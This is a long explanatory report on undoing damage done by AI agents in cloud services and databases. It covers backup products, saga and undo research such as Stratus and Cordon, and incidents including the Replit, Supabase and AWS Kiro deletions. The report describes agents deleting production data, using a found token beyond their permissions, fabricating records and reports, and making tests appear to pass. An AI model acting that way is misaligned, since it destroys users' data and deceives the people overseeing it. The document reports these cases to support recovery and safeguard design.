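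A snapshot may also capture a database halfway through a change, for example after it has recorded a sale but before it has reduced the stock count. Databases handle this by keeping a log of transactions, which are groups of changes that must all take effect or all fail. The database writes each change to the log before writing it to the tables on disk. When it starts up from a snapshot, it uses the log to restore any missing changes from finished transactions and discard changes from unfinished ones. Two separate databases don't share a log, so if their snapshots are a few seconds apart, one may show a payment for an order that the other doesn't contain.

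Point-in-time recovery, which Railway also offers, starts from an earlier full copy and replays this log up to the moment the tenant chose. It normally can't skip one bad change and replay the later ones, because the later entries describe changes to the database as the bad change left it.

Suppose an online shop receives one order a minute and takes a snapshot of its database at 09:00. At 09:40 an agent, told to remove test orders, deletes 30 genuine ones. Twenty were placed before 09:00 and ten after. The shop keeps taking valid orders until 10:00, when somebody notices the mistake and closes the checkout. By then it has received 60 orders since the snapshot.

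| Method | Deleted orders recovered | Other orders lost |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole 09:00 snapshot | 20 of 30 | 50 |
| Restore the whole database to just before 09:40 | 30 of 30 | 20 |
| Copy missing orders from the 09:00 snapshot | 20 of 30 | 0 |
| Copy missing orders from a copy rebuilt to just before 09:40 | 30 of 30 | 0 |

The first two methods restore all the data, and the other two repair only selected parts. Restoring the whole snapshot would leave the shop worse off than doing nothing, because it brings back 20 orders and erases 50. The log improves both approaches because it can recover the ten newer orders that the agent deleted, which were never in a snapshot.

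A full restore erases more data the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. If nobody noticed until 17:00, returning the whole database to 09:40 would erase 440 orders instead of 20. A selective repair would still erase none, but the warehouse would have worked from an incomplete list all day.

Full restoration is still the better choice when the damage is everywhere, or when nobody has done any valid work since it happened. Lemkin's project was probably close to the second case, because he had ordered a freeze. Masad's one-click restore returns the "entire project state", which suits one person's stopped project far better than a shop that is still selling. Whichever method a tenant chooses, it should first take a snapshot of the damaged database. The shop could then restore everything to 09:40 and re-enter the last 20 orders from that snapshot. An investigator could also use it to see what the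 agent did.

### When other people have changed the same records

Restoring deleted orders selectively is fairly easy because it doesn't overwrite anything. But if the agent changed the delivery address on 30 orders, and one customer noticed and entered a new address at 09:50, copying all 30 old addresses back would erase that customer's correction.

A careful repair compares three addresses for each order: the one before the error, the one the agent wrote and the current one. If the current address is still the one the agent wrote, the repair can restore the old one. If it is different, somebody has changed it since, and a person should decide which address to keep. This comparison requires a record of what the agent wrote as well as a snapshot.

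The backup company HYCU gives a harder example in *AI Resilience Part 5*, published on 3 December 2026. An agent wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity in Salesforce, a system for managing customer records. The sales forecast recalculates, and a workflow in another system reassigns staff. Within the hour, an account executive adds notes about an important customer meeting to the same opportunity. Restoring the whole record could erase those notes. Restoring only the field that the agent changed would keep them, but the forecast and staffing plan might still reflect the mistake. Someone would have to correct those separately, and the staff may already have started their new work.

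A tenant can prepare for selective repair without buying a special product. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that agents should leave critical changes to ordinary scripts, which can write an "undo file" containing the original values or the exact opposite operation. In the shop's case, a deletion script would save the 30 orders before removing them. The file must be stored where the agent can't change it. It only covers changes made through the script, so an agent that also has the database password can make changes the file doesn't record.

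Another consultant, CJ Combs, described a cleaning company whose agent files job-completion forms and might overwrite a good record, which could affect what people are paid. Combs added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary area, looks for duplicates or signs of overwriting, and lets an employee undo a mistake. Fixing a mistake this way is probably easier than searching old snapshots after payday, but it depends on the second agent spotting the problem.

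Some agents have their own undo, but it can be limited in scope. In Docker's *Snapshots*, the "/undo" command restores files on disk from the latest snapshot but doesn't change the conversation. If the agent had also changed a remote database, that change would remain. The reversed edits would also still appear as done in the conversation, so the user should tell the agent about the undo before giving it more work.

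### Rubrik's Agent Rewind

Lemkin announced on 18 July 2025 that he had recovered his data through a rollback. Less than a month later, on 12 August, Rubrik, which sells backup and security software, announced Agent Rewind. In its launch post, *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025), Rubrik used the Replit incident as a warning and wrongly said that nobody discovered the damage "until it was too late". The incident is better evidence that recovery instructions need to be clear than that a backup was missing.

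The product does address the real difficulty of finding out what an agent changed. Rubrik's August 2025 brief describes a record of the agent's instructions, memory, plans and each tool it used, including the inputs and outputs. A separate backup system holds snapshots of the tenant's data. When an administrator selects a harmful action, Agent Rewind helps match it to an earlier healthy snapshot, according to Rubrik (2026). The shop could then open the 09:40 deletion, see the instruction that led to it and restore the missing orders.

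Rubrik says it can restore files, databases, configurations and code repositories, among other things, and gives a dropped database and deleted Salesforce opportunities as examples. It claims that Agent Rewind reverses only the agent's changes. In its launch example, a quoting agent changes one field and breaks the link between a deal and the customer's account, with no error message. Weeks later, restoring the whole system would not be an option, but a record of the agent's edits could lead someone to the broken link.

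Rubrik now promises recovery in minutes with "no data loss", but its product page doesn't give test results or specify how much data this covers. The promise depends on when Rubrik takes the snapshots. *Rubrik Safeguards Agentic Workflows with Agent Rewind*, an assessment by the analyst firm NAND Research, describes snapshots taken before agent actions, which would preserve all 30 of the shop's orders. Rubrik's launch post describes a return to a "safe and recent recovery point". If the most recent point was 09:00, it would not include the ten newer orders. A buyer should ask which description applies to each system it wants to protect.

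The firm's assessment covers the product's design and does not report a trial. A useful independent test would have an agent and several people edit the same database for an hour, then use the product to reverse only the agent's changes. The testers would count the agent's changes that the product missed and the people's changes that it wrongly reversed. A tenant could run this test on a copy of its own data before paying for the product.

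Restoring from snapshots has limits. Devvret Rishi, who runs Rubrik's AI business, told IT Brew that the snapshots cover environments that the company's Agent Cloud product already monitors. He also warned that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

According to NAND Research, agents must also expose their actions through an interface that Agent Rewind can record, which may take extra development work for custom or older agents. At launch, Rubrik promised compatibility with "any custom AI agent", but this presumably requires somebody to connect the agent first. An agent that sends a command straight to the provider with a token it has found, as PocketOS's did, may leave no entry in the record that links actions to data. The tenant would then have to compare snapshots by hand.

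Rubrik made Agent Cloud, which includes Agent Rewind, generally available in February 2026. A month later, its brief on Agent Cloud still included the line "Not all features of Rubrik Agent Cloud are currently available". On its current page, Rubrik also advertises an AI system that interprets the tenant's written policies and can start a rewind automatically when it detects a violation. This could save time at night, but the system might mistake a legitimate change for a violation and reverse it. Azure SQL Database, by contrast, measures a change's effect before undoing it. A tenant would be wise to require a person's approval for automatic rewinds until it has seen how often they are right.

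### Commvault, and how many companies have tested an undo

Another backup company, Commvault, announced a similar product called AI Protect in April 2026. Commvault described it in the future tense, saying it "will help" organisations understand and recover from agents' changes. By November the company was calling it AgentRecover. It planned early access that month for agents built on Microsoft Foundry and in December for those on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore.

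Commvault promises less than Rubrik does. It intends to map the data and applications that an agent uses, record the agent's actions and help the tenant decide what to restore. Commvault's *AI Agents Are Everywhere. Do You Know What They're Doing?* (2026) says this "does not imply selective reversal of only the agent's changes". The shop might therefore learn exactly which orders the agent deleted and still have to copy them back itself. The company also points out that showing a gap in a tenant's backups doesn't close it. The product isn't widely available yet, so tenants can't rely on it.

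Few companies seem ready to reverse an agent's actions. For *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), Economist Enterprise surveyed 804 senior decision-makers at companies that already ran agents and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Only 30% reported robust, fully tested rollback, and 43% said their recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Rubrik supported the survey and sells tools for reversing agents' actions, so the finding that 98% had suffered a disruptive incident deserves some caution. The 30% figure is more believable, because executives have little reason to understate their preparations.

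### Keeping a copy with another company

A tenant can keep its backups with the provider that runs its database, with a separate company, or both. The main advantage of a separate company, which applied to PocketOS, is that an agent with full rights in the provider's account can't use them to delete the outside copy. That copy also survives if the provider closes the account by mistake.

The copy costs money to store, and providers often charge for data that leaves their platform. Restoring from it is also slower. A two-terabyte database takes almost four and a half hours to return over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, even if nothing else slows the transfer. The copy is also often older. If the shop exported its database every night at 02:00, the export would contain none of that morning's orders.

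The more awkward drawback is that a backup company needs access to read everything it protects, and permission to write if it is to repair data in place. A product that records agents' instructions and memory collects even more, since employees may paste customer details or passwords into their requests. Rubrik says it protects its stored copies with measures such as multi-factor login and a rule that several people must authorise certain operations. These measures make misuse harder, but the tenant is still trusting a second company with most of its data.

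If a tenant encrypted its exports with a key that only it holds, the backup company couldn't read them, but it also couldn't pick out 30 missing orders. Encrypted exports therefore suit recovery from disasters such as a deleted account, while selective repair needs a system that can read the data. An administrator can grant write access only when a repair begins and withdraw it afterwards.

For most small tenants, it probably makes sense to use the provider's point-in-time recovery for everyday mistakes and keep an encrypted nightly copy elsewhere. A company where many agents edit shared records has more reason to pay a third party to trace the agents' changes.

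### What snapshots can't restore

In July 2026, a developer's own agent reset a live database on Supabase, a platform that hosts databases. Backups restored only part of the data, a worse outcome than in Lemkin's earlier case. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells the developer's Reddit post, so the account relies on one person's word.

The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands on its own. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command from Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure. Prisma makes the comparison using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from outdated instructions.

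The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were lost entirely because they weren't in the old instructions. Requiring approval might not have prevented this, since "diff" normally means a comparison, and a reviewer who let read-only commands through could easily have approved the command. Unlike Replit's agent, this one promptly and correctly reported that it had destroyed the database.

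The developer pieced together much of the content from backups and other sources, but still had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov doesn't say how old the backups were or why they weren't enough. It was a personal project with nothing critical in it, so the developer mostly lost time. A business in the same position would also have to be careful about what it restored, because one of the two missing tables held API keys, and restoring an old copy can bring back revoked keys.

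Snapshots at least suit this kind of damage. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a collection of cases by the data-security company Cyera, can help a tenant see how much of the damage agents do is of this kind. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They kept 344 cases relevant to businesses, and counted 188 in which an AI system caused harm without an outside attacker.

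The figures may be unreliable. The study also describes the 188 as cases that involved production environments, which is a different criterion. Its three main categories contain 218 incidents, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Three of the cases involve a bill of exactly $47,000, so some may be retellings of the same event. The summary of PocketOS's loss describes some recent data as permanently lost, although Railway reported a full recovery.

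Public reports are also a biased sample. A deleted database makes a good story and its owner often asks for help in public, while a company that finds a leaked password may quietly replace it. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that such cases are probably underreported. The collection can therefore show what kinds of damage occur, but not how common each is.

Its largest category, real-world damage, has 137 incidents. Just under half of these (65) were deletions of data, files or code, which a snapshot can usually reverse if one exists and the agent couldn't delete it too. Snapshots could have reversed at most those 65, since some of the users had no backup.

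Another 23 were silent failures, such as invented records or tests that appeared to pass. A snapshot may contain the correct earlier values, but someone has to notice the error before that snapshot expires, and every snapshot taken after the error contains the false values. If an agent invented a result for work it never did, no correct earlier version exists. Lemkin also complained that Replit's agent produced fake data and fake reports. Fake records are easy to delete once someone finds them, but the real ones must come from another source.

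The study counts 30 disruptions of services or physical systems and, in a separate category, 22 exposures of data or secrets. Restoring an old configuration may end an outage, but customers have still lost hours of service. If someone has already read an exposed password, the owner has to replace it, because restoring the database won't make it secret again.

The remaining 19 incidents were financial. In one, a looping agent made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a weekend and ran up one of the $47,000 bills. No backup could recover that money, and the service had done what the agent asked, so the customer had a weak claim to a refund. A $500 spending limit that paused the agent would have avoided about 99% of the bill.

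## Stratus, Cordon and other experiments in undoing agents' actions

A snapshot can bring back deleted data, but an agent working in a cloud usually changes more than data. In one job it may start servers, edit firewall rules and email people. If the job fails halfway, somebody has to undo several kinds of action in several systems. Researchers have tried to automate this by reversing the actions afterwards, or by holding them back until the whole job succeeds.

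### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction takes effect completely or not at all, because the database controls every record involved and logs the changes. A cloud job often involves several systems with no common log, so none of them can cancel the whole job.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a looser arrangement called a saga. Each step takes effect immediately and has its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

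Suppose an agent is moving an online shop to a larger server, and the third of four steps fails.

| Step | Result | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start the new server | Done | Delete the new server |
| 2. Email the payment company, asking it to let the new server's address through its firewall | Done | Email again to withdraw the request |
| 3. Copy the shop's database to the new server | Failed partway | Delete the partial copy |
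| 4. Delete the old server | Never ran | None |

The agent clears away the partial copy, sends the second email and then deletes the new server. If it deleted the server first, the cloud provider could give the server's address to another customer while the payment company's firewall still let that address in. Even with the email sent first, the payment company may not read it until the next day, so the agent should keep the address reserved until the company confirms.

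The shop's own systems are then back in their original state, but the payment company has received two emails and may have a firewall rule to remove. A compensating action can also fail, for example because the mail system is down, and then a person has to complete it.

The agent could avoid most of this by copying the database first and emailing the payment company afterwards, since the company doesn't need the address until the shop switches servers. The failure would then waste only a few minutes of server time. But some effects can't be delayed. For example, a warning that the shop will close for maintenance is useless once the maintenance is over.

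### Why playing cloud commands backwards fails

A saga needs a compensating action for every step, and those actions have to work in reverse order. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) found in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* that this approach doesn't work on AWS. The Australian team had run into the problem while developing a product, when failed experiments left AWS resources in arbitrary states that somebody had to clean up.

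One difficulty is automatic scaling, where a rule sets how many servers AWS runs. If an administrator raises the number from two to four, AWS starts two more servers. Undoing these events in reverse order means deleting the new servers first, but AWS replaces them because the rule still requires four. The administrator has to set the number back to two first. Attaching a disk to a running server is also easier than detaching it, and a deleted resource cannot be recovered.

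The team's system starts with a checkpoint, a record of which resources exist and how they are connected. After that, it only marks resources as deleted until the administrator commits the changes, and then it destroys them. To roll back, it reads the current state and passes it, along with the checkpoint, to a planner, a program that searches for a series of commands leading from the current state back to the checkpoint. The planner, an older kind of AI than a language model, relies on a hand-written description of what each command requires and changes. For instance, deleting a disk requires the disk to be available.

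In the team's example, someone terminates a server that has a fixed internet address. That takes one command, but undoing it takes three: undelete the server, start it and reattach the address. The planner also prepares alternatives in case a command fails.

Weber, Wada and colleagues tested about 70 planning situations. Their follow-up, *Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (2013), reported that practical cases needed at most 20 steps. Finding a plan took seconds at most, but carrying out a ten-step plan took about 145 seconds.

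The follow-up also checks whether operations can be undone before they run. Many operations only seem reversible. A server that someone stops and restarts may come back with a different internet address, which matters if another company's firewall is configured for the old one. The user lists the properties that must be restorable, and the checker looks for a way to restore them from every state an operation could produce. It checked 35 kinds of action in 11 seconds, solving 1,330 planning problems. Weber and colleagues proposed using the result to warn users before an irreversible operation. The same check could determine when an agent needs approval, so that a person reviews mainly the actions that can't be undone.

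The system restores the arrangement of resources but not the contents of the disks, and it protects only commands that go through it. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*, a later article by the team, identifies the underlying problem as cloud customers' limited visibility and indirect control. The provider can put the delay where nobody can bypass it, as AWS did for disk volumes with its optional Recycle Bin, 13 years after the first paper.

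### Stratus: repairs that undo themselves

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system that repairs cloud services without human approval. It was built for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. It has four agents based on language models: one detects failures, one diagnoses them, one plans and carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that didn't work. Ordinary code decides which agent runs next, and the detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

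The central rule is that a failed repair must not leave the system worse than before. Stratus measures how bad things are with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Stratus records the state and its severity, runs a repair of at most 20 commands, and measures the severity again. It keeps the repair if the severity has not risen. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

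In one of the team's examples, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity climbs from 15 to 24 and then 30, so Stratus reverses the repair and severity returns to 15. A good upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 and then lowers it to 11, and Stratus keeps the upgrade. If Stratus judged each command separately, it would stop the good upgrade at 22.

Since no attempt can end with a higher severity than it started with, no series of attempts can either. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, that only one agent changes the system at a time, and that nothing besides the agents' commands changes it. In a live service, traffic could double during a good repair, and Stratus might then undo it. The guarantee also does not cover the time during an attempt, so customers would still experience the service at severity 30.

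Stratus saves the affected resource's state with each change and undoes changes by restoring the saved states in reverse order. This works better on Kubernetes than it did on AWS in 2012. A Kubernetes user describes the setup they want and the system works out the steps, so restoring an old description is often enough, without a planner. Stratus rejects actions that it can't undo and replaces some destructive ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

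The team tested Stratus on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, which introduce faults into emulated cloud systems. The table shows how many problems Stratus solved using the model GPT-4o, and what happened when the team removed undo or retries.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 (69.2%) | 9 (50.0%) |
| Retries without undo | 3 (23.1%) | 9 (50.0%) |
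| One attempt only | 2 (15.4%) | 2 (11.1%) |

With the same model, the best competing agent solved 46.2% on AIOpsLab, and ITBench's own agent solved 9.2% there.

Undo made a large difference on AIOpsLab. Without it, each failed repair left behind changes that the next attempt had to deal with, and retrying solved only one extra problem. On ITBench, undo made no difference to the score. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected programs cleared the fault, because the software that injected the fault didn't recognise the restarted copy. A real configuration error would survive a restart, so the ITBench score is weak evidence of how well Stratus repairs lasting faults.

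Stratus took an average of about 13.5 minutes and cost 88 cents per AIOpsLab problem, while the runner-up took less than four minutes and cost 21 cents. Stratus is still cheap compared with an engineer's time, but it retried at least five times in more than 30% of the problems. On a live service, each failed attempt could disturb customers again.

The tests are so small that a single AIOpsLab problem accounts for almost eight percentage points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably get more repairs right the first time and need undo less. The main results count solved problems but don't measure how often an unsolved problem ended up worse than it began, which the rule is meant to prevent.

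Stratus also can't detect harm that its severity score leaves out. If an agent stopped a stream of login errors by letting everyone in without a password, the alerts would clear and the service would work, so Stratus would keep the change. Chen and colleagues argue that undo still has value on ITBench because side effects that trigger no alert could otherwise build up. That is true for failed attempts, which Stratus reverses, but Stratus would keep the side effects of a repair that appears to succeed.

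### Cordon: holding effects back until the task is finished

Stratus changes the live system and reverses its mistakes, while *Cordon* keeps an agent's changes away from the live system until the whole task has passed a check. A different team, Chen, Dong and colleagues, presented *Cordon* in June 2026.

Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in shadow state, a private view of the files where only the agent sees its edits. Cordon puts messages and other outward actions into a queue called the effect outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each later result.

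At the end of a task, Cordon checks the files, messages and permissions together. If they pass, it commits the task by applying the file changes and releasing the messages. If they fail, it aborts the task by discarding the changes and cancelling the messages. It can also hold a single action until a person approves it.

The team gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on call. Each step looks routine, but the message may reveal something derived from the secret. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key could miss a reworded or encoded version. Cordon can trace the message back to the logs and stop it from being sent.

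In the online shop's case, Cordon's outbox could hold the email to the payment company until the database copy succeeded. Holding back the command that starts the new server wouldn't work, because the server has to exist before the database can be copied to it. Staging suits effects whose results the agent doesn't need yet, but agents need the results of many cloud commands before they can continue.

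The main test used 45 workflows, each designed to end in a harmful effect. The team compared Cordon with an unprotected agent and five common defences: fixed rules for each tool, human approval of individual calls, sandboxes, snapshots and filters on outgoing text. The unprotected agent caused harm in all 45 workflows. Cordon stopped the harm in all 45, while simplified versions of existing defences stopped it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26.

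The team built these workflows around the kinds of violation that Cordon looks for, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle mistakes nobody foresaw. The team also seems to have tested each workflow with only one type of existing defence, and a tenant that combined several might do better. Cordon didn't noticeably hinder ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 100% either way on part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks.

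A separate test measured rollback in 15 trials of five scripted failures and compared the results with those of Git, which programmers commonly use to undo changes. The test used local files rather than cloud services and involved no language model.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median leftover changes | Tasks that could resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
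| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git restore and reset left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed most of them, but Git still failed where the agent had changed a file's permissions. So returning to an earlier Git version may not undo everything an agent did on a tenant's computer.

Cordon took only 4.17 milliseconds because the real files never changed and it just had to discard the shadow version. The whole sequence, from the failed step to the check that work could continue, took longer than with the Git methods (a median of 179 milliseconds, compared with 100 to 111) because Cordon copies the agent's working folder before it runs a command. Copying is practical for a folder of code but not for a two-terabyte database.

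Cordon's sandbox would probably have prevented PocketOS's loss. It blocks network connections by default, so the agent could not have sent the deletion command unless somebody had allowed connections to Railway. Cordon's rollback would not have helped, because it can't take back a command that has reached an outside service, though Cordon can record the command for an audit or a compensating action.

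### Undo as a feature of the platform

Few researchers have worked on undo for agents. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call rollback "the rarest capability" in *Always-On Agents*, their June survey of agents that retain information between sessions. They collected 435 works, mostly from 2023 to 2026, and describe the collection as a map of the field, not a complete census. The survey covers research on agents' memories, permissions and commitments, so it doesn't show how many cloud providers offer an undo.

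*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) mentions a theory in which every action is idempotent (safe to repeat), reversible, compensable or irreversible. The company that built a service can usually classify its actions best, which is a good reason to put undo in the platform instead of leaving it to each tenant.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command line that accepts instructions in ordinary language. Most of the design concerns files on one computer, but it also includes changes to the interfaces of outside services. A provider would write an "undo" routine for each command, and every reply would include an "undo context" explaining how to request the reversal and when the option expires.

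If one service calls others, it returns the earliest of their deadlines. For example, an agent might ask a hosting company to retire a website. The company deletes a volume that it can restore for 48 hours and gives up a domain name that it can reclaim for one hour, so the agent has one hour to reverse the whole job. The company could still restore the volume after that, so a good reply should list the separate deadlines too.

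With an undo context, the Railway user who kept repeating a deletion command would have learned that the deletion was already pending and how to cancel it. Undo may also be partial. Gyawali and colleagues note that a cloud service might reverse an action but not the payment for it. They haven't built the undo routines, so nobody knows how much work these would be for providers.

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, which appeared in October 2026 ahead of its journal volume, go further and ask platforms for five features:

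- A label on every command that identifies the job it belongs to, so that the provider can reverse the whole job.
- Changes that stay tentative until the agent confirms them, or that have a compensating action.
- Commands that run only if the facts the agent relied on are still true.
- A statement for each operation of whether it only reads, is safe to repeat or can be reversed, and how.
- Cheap private copies of data, where agents can try out changes before merging them.

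The conditional commands would solve the problem of outdated approvals on Azure and AWS. If the command to restart prod-api included the condition "only if memory is above 90%", the platform would refuse to run it once memory use had returned to normal. The private copies would give cloud agents something like Cordon's shadow state without having to copy all of a large database.

### Who pays for the undo button

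In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss "rollback infrastructure", which includes both the means of reversing an agent's actions and a way for people to request a reversal. They expect it to help correct mistakes, limit the spread of malicious messages between agents, and make some deals possible. For example, two users might let their agents trade on the condition that the sale is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

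Businesses may resist, because orders that customers can cancel at any time make planning harder. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits justify it, much as US law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

Their more interesting worry is moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else bears the cost. Suppose a tenant's agent makes one mistake a month that costs $1,000 to fix, and a reviewer who costs $200 a month would prevent half of these mistakes. If the tenant pays for its own mistakes, the reviewer saves it $500 a month on average and is worth hiring. If the provider reverses mistakes for free, the tenant saves $200 a month by dismissing the reviewer, and the provider's costs rise by $500 a month on average.

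Chan and colleagues propose insurance terms as a remedy, such as premiums, deductibles (a fixed amount the customer pays towards each claim) and co-payments. A flat premium wouldn't help in this example, because the tenant pays the same with or without the reviewer. A charge for each reversal would help if it were more than $400, because the review costs $200 and prevents half a mistake a month.

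Moral hazard is a reason to price undo carefully, but a poor reason to withhold it. PocketOS had a terrible weekend even though it recovered its data, so tenants have plenty of reason to avoid mistakes even when recovery is free. A high charge could also make a small company hesitate while its recovery period runs out. If the provider supplied the agent that made the mistake, charging the tenant would weaken the provider's incentive to improve the agent. The provider should then bear the cost of recovery, unless the tenant caused the error by giving the agent wrong instructions.

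### Effects that other people have seen or used

Even a platform with all these features couldn't reverse everything. Chan and colleagues give the example of physical harm by a robot, which can only be prevented or compensated for. Payments are easier to reverse, because a business can often reserve the money first and collect it later. An agent that reserves $300 for a hotel room can release the reservation if the flight booking fails. After the money is collected, the agent needs a refund, which depends on the hotel's terms.

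Restoring an agent to a checkpoint can add to the damage, because the agent may resend emails or payments unless the system has a record of them. It may also repeat the original mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed agent runs. It judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35, and that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

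Undoing a change is harder once something else depends on it. Gyawali and colleagues describe one operation that installs a software package and a later one that installs a second package, which needs the first. If a user undoes only the first installation, the second package may stop working. A system can compare version numbers to detect that two operations changed the same file, but these two may have changed different files. To detect the dependency, the system would need to track what each program reads as well as what it writes.

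People may also rely on a change before it is undone. If an agent wrongly cuts a price from $90 to $9, an administrator can restore the price in seconds, but 40 customers may already have ordered. An undo routine cannot decide whether the shop should honour those orders or cancel them and apologise.

Undoing one agent's action is also difficult when another agent has since changed the same data. Suppose one agent raises a service from four servers to six, another later raises it from six to eight, and the tenant then finds that the first agent was wrong. Restoring the original four servers would also erase the second agent's change. Subtracting the first agent's two servers leaves six, which is right if the second agent meant to add two servers but wrong if it had calculated that the traffic needed eight. The command log may not show which it meant.

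Mraz and colleagues tested how such conflicts arise when several agents work on code at once. In one task, agents had to remove an outdated setting from Django, a tool for building websites. Two of them edited the same test file, and one could silently overwrite the other's work. The agents succeeded when they worked one at a time. Working in parallel took about 40% less time but produced errors, even though the agents started their tasks in the planned order. The team then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies. With the corrected plan, the agents succeeded and took about 20% less time than working one at a time.

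The team's remedy is to record everything each task reads and writes, which it calls the task's footprint. If an agent's work turns out to be wrong, the system reverses that agent's changes and any later work that relied on them, and leaves everything else alone. In the server example, the second agent had read the figure of six before choosing eight, so the system would flag its decision too. The agent could look at the traffic again and choose a new number. This seems better than guessing what the agent meant. But an agent reads so much that a careful system could flag a lot of work that was fine.

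Stratus avoids these conflicts with a lock that lets only one of its agents make changes at a time. The lock controls only Stratus's own agents, so administrators, scheduled scripts and other companies' agents can still make changes in the tenant's cloud. The provider's own automation can also change the tenant's resources while the tenant's agents are waiting their turn.

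## AWS Cost Explorer and UniSuper: automation that the customer does not control

Azure SQL Database lets tenants switch off automatic tuning, but most of the automation that providers run for themselves has no such switch. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows tenants their spending, stopped working in one region in an incident that involved Amazon's own AI agent. In May 2024, Google Cloud acknowledged that its software had deleted a private cloud holding hundreds of virtual machines belonging to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund. The customers had no way to stop either event.

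### Kiro and Cost Explorer

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a system AWS customers use had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. AWS reportedly gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who ran them. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required.

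Amazon called the interruption "an extremely limited event" and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said only Cost Explorer had failed, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The region was one of AWS's two in mainland China.

In both accounts, AWS's cost tools were interrupted in December, an AI tool was involved (AWS called this "a coincidence") and an engineer had too much access. In its public reply, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion. It calls the interruption brief but doesn't say how long it lasted.

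Accounts differ on the cause and on whether there was a second outage. Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second one involving Amazon Q Developer, a different AI tool. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

Both sides could be right about the cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, whoever requested it. But the role only made the deletion possible, and an engineer working by hand might not have chosen such a drastic fix. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, which is weaker than evidence that they aren't.

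By default, Kiro requests authorisation before it acts. Either the engineer approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the request closely, or somebody had configured Kiro to act without authorisation. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the latter. In both cases, nobody else had to approve the change before it reached a live service.

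Amazon has since trained its staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The Decoder thinks these measures don't fit well with Amazon's explanation, but requiring a second reviewer is just as sensible a safeguard against human error.

### Whose mistake "user error" was

The user in this "user error" was an Amazon engineer using Kiro to work on Amazon's own service, not a customer, as the term usually suggests in the cloud business. Customers hadn't chosen Kiro or given it any permissions, and they couldn't have reviewed the change. It makes little difference to them whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake, because AWS was responsible for both.

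Amazon also sells Kiro to customers, and the distinction matters more to tenants that use it. If a tenant's engineer gives Kiro too broad a role and it deletes the tenant's database, the "user" is the tenant. Amazon could then give the same explanation, and the tenant would probably bear the loss under the shared responsibility model.

### UniSuper: a deletion scheduled a year ahead

UniSuper manages retirement savings for more than 647,000 people. It rented private clouds from Google Cloud VMware Engine, a service that runs a customer's virtual machines on VMware's software. An ordinary program, with no AI involved, carried out the deletion by following a rule that Google's staff didn't know they had triggered.

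Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the mistake to early 2023. Google staff used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds because the usual process couldn't meet its capacity needs. They left one field blank, and the system filled it with a default that nobody knew about, a fixed one-year term after which the private cloud would be deleted automatically.

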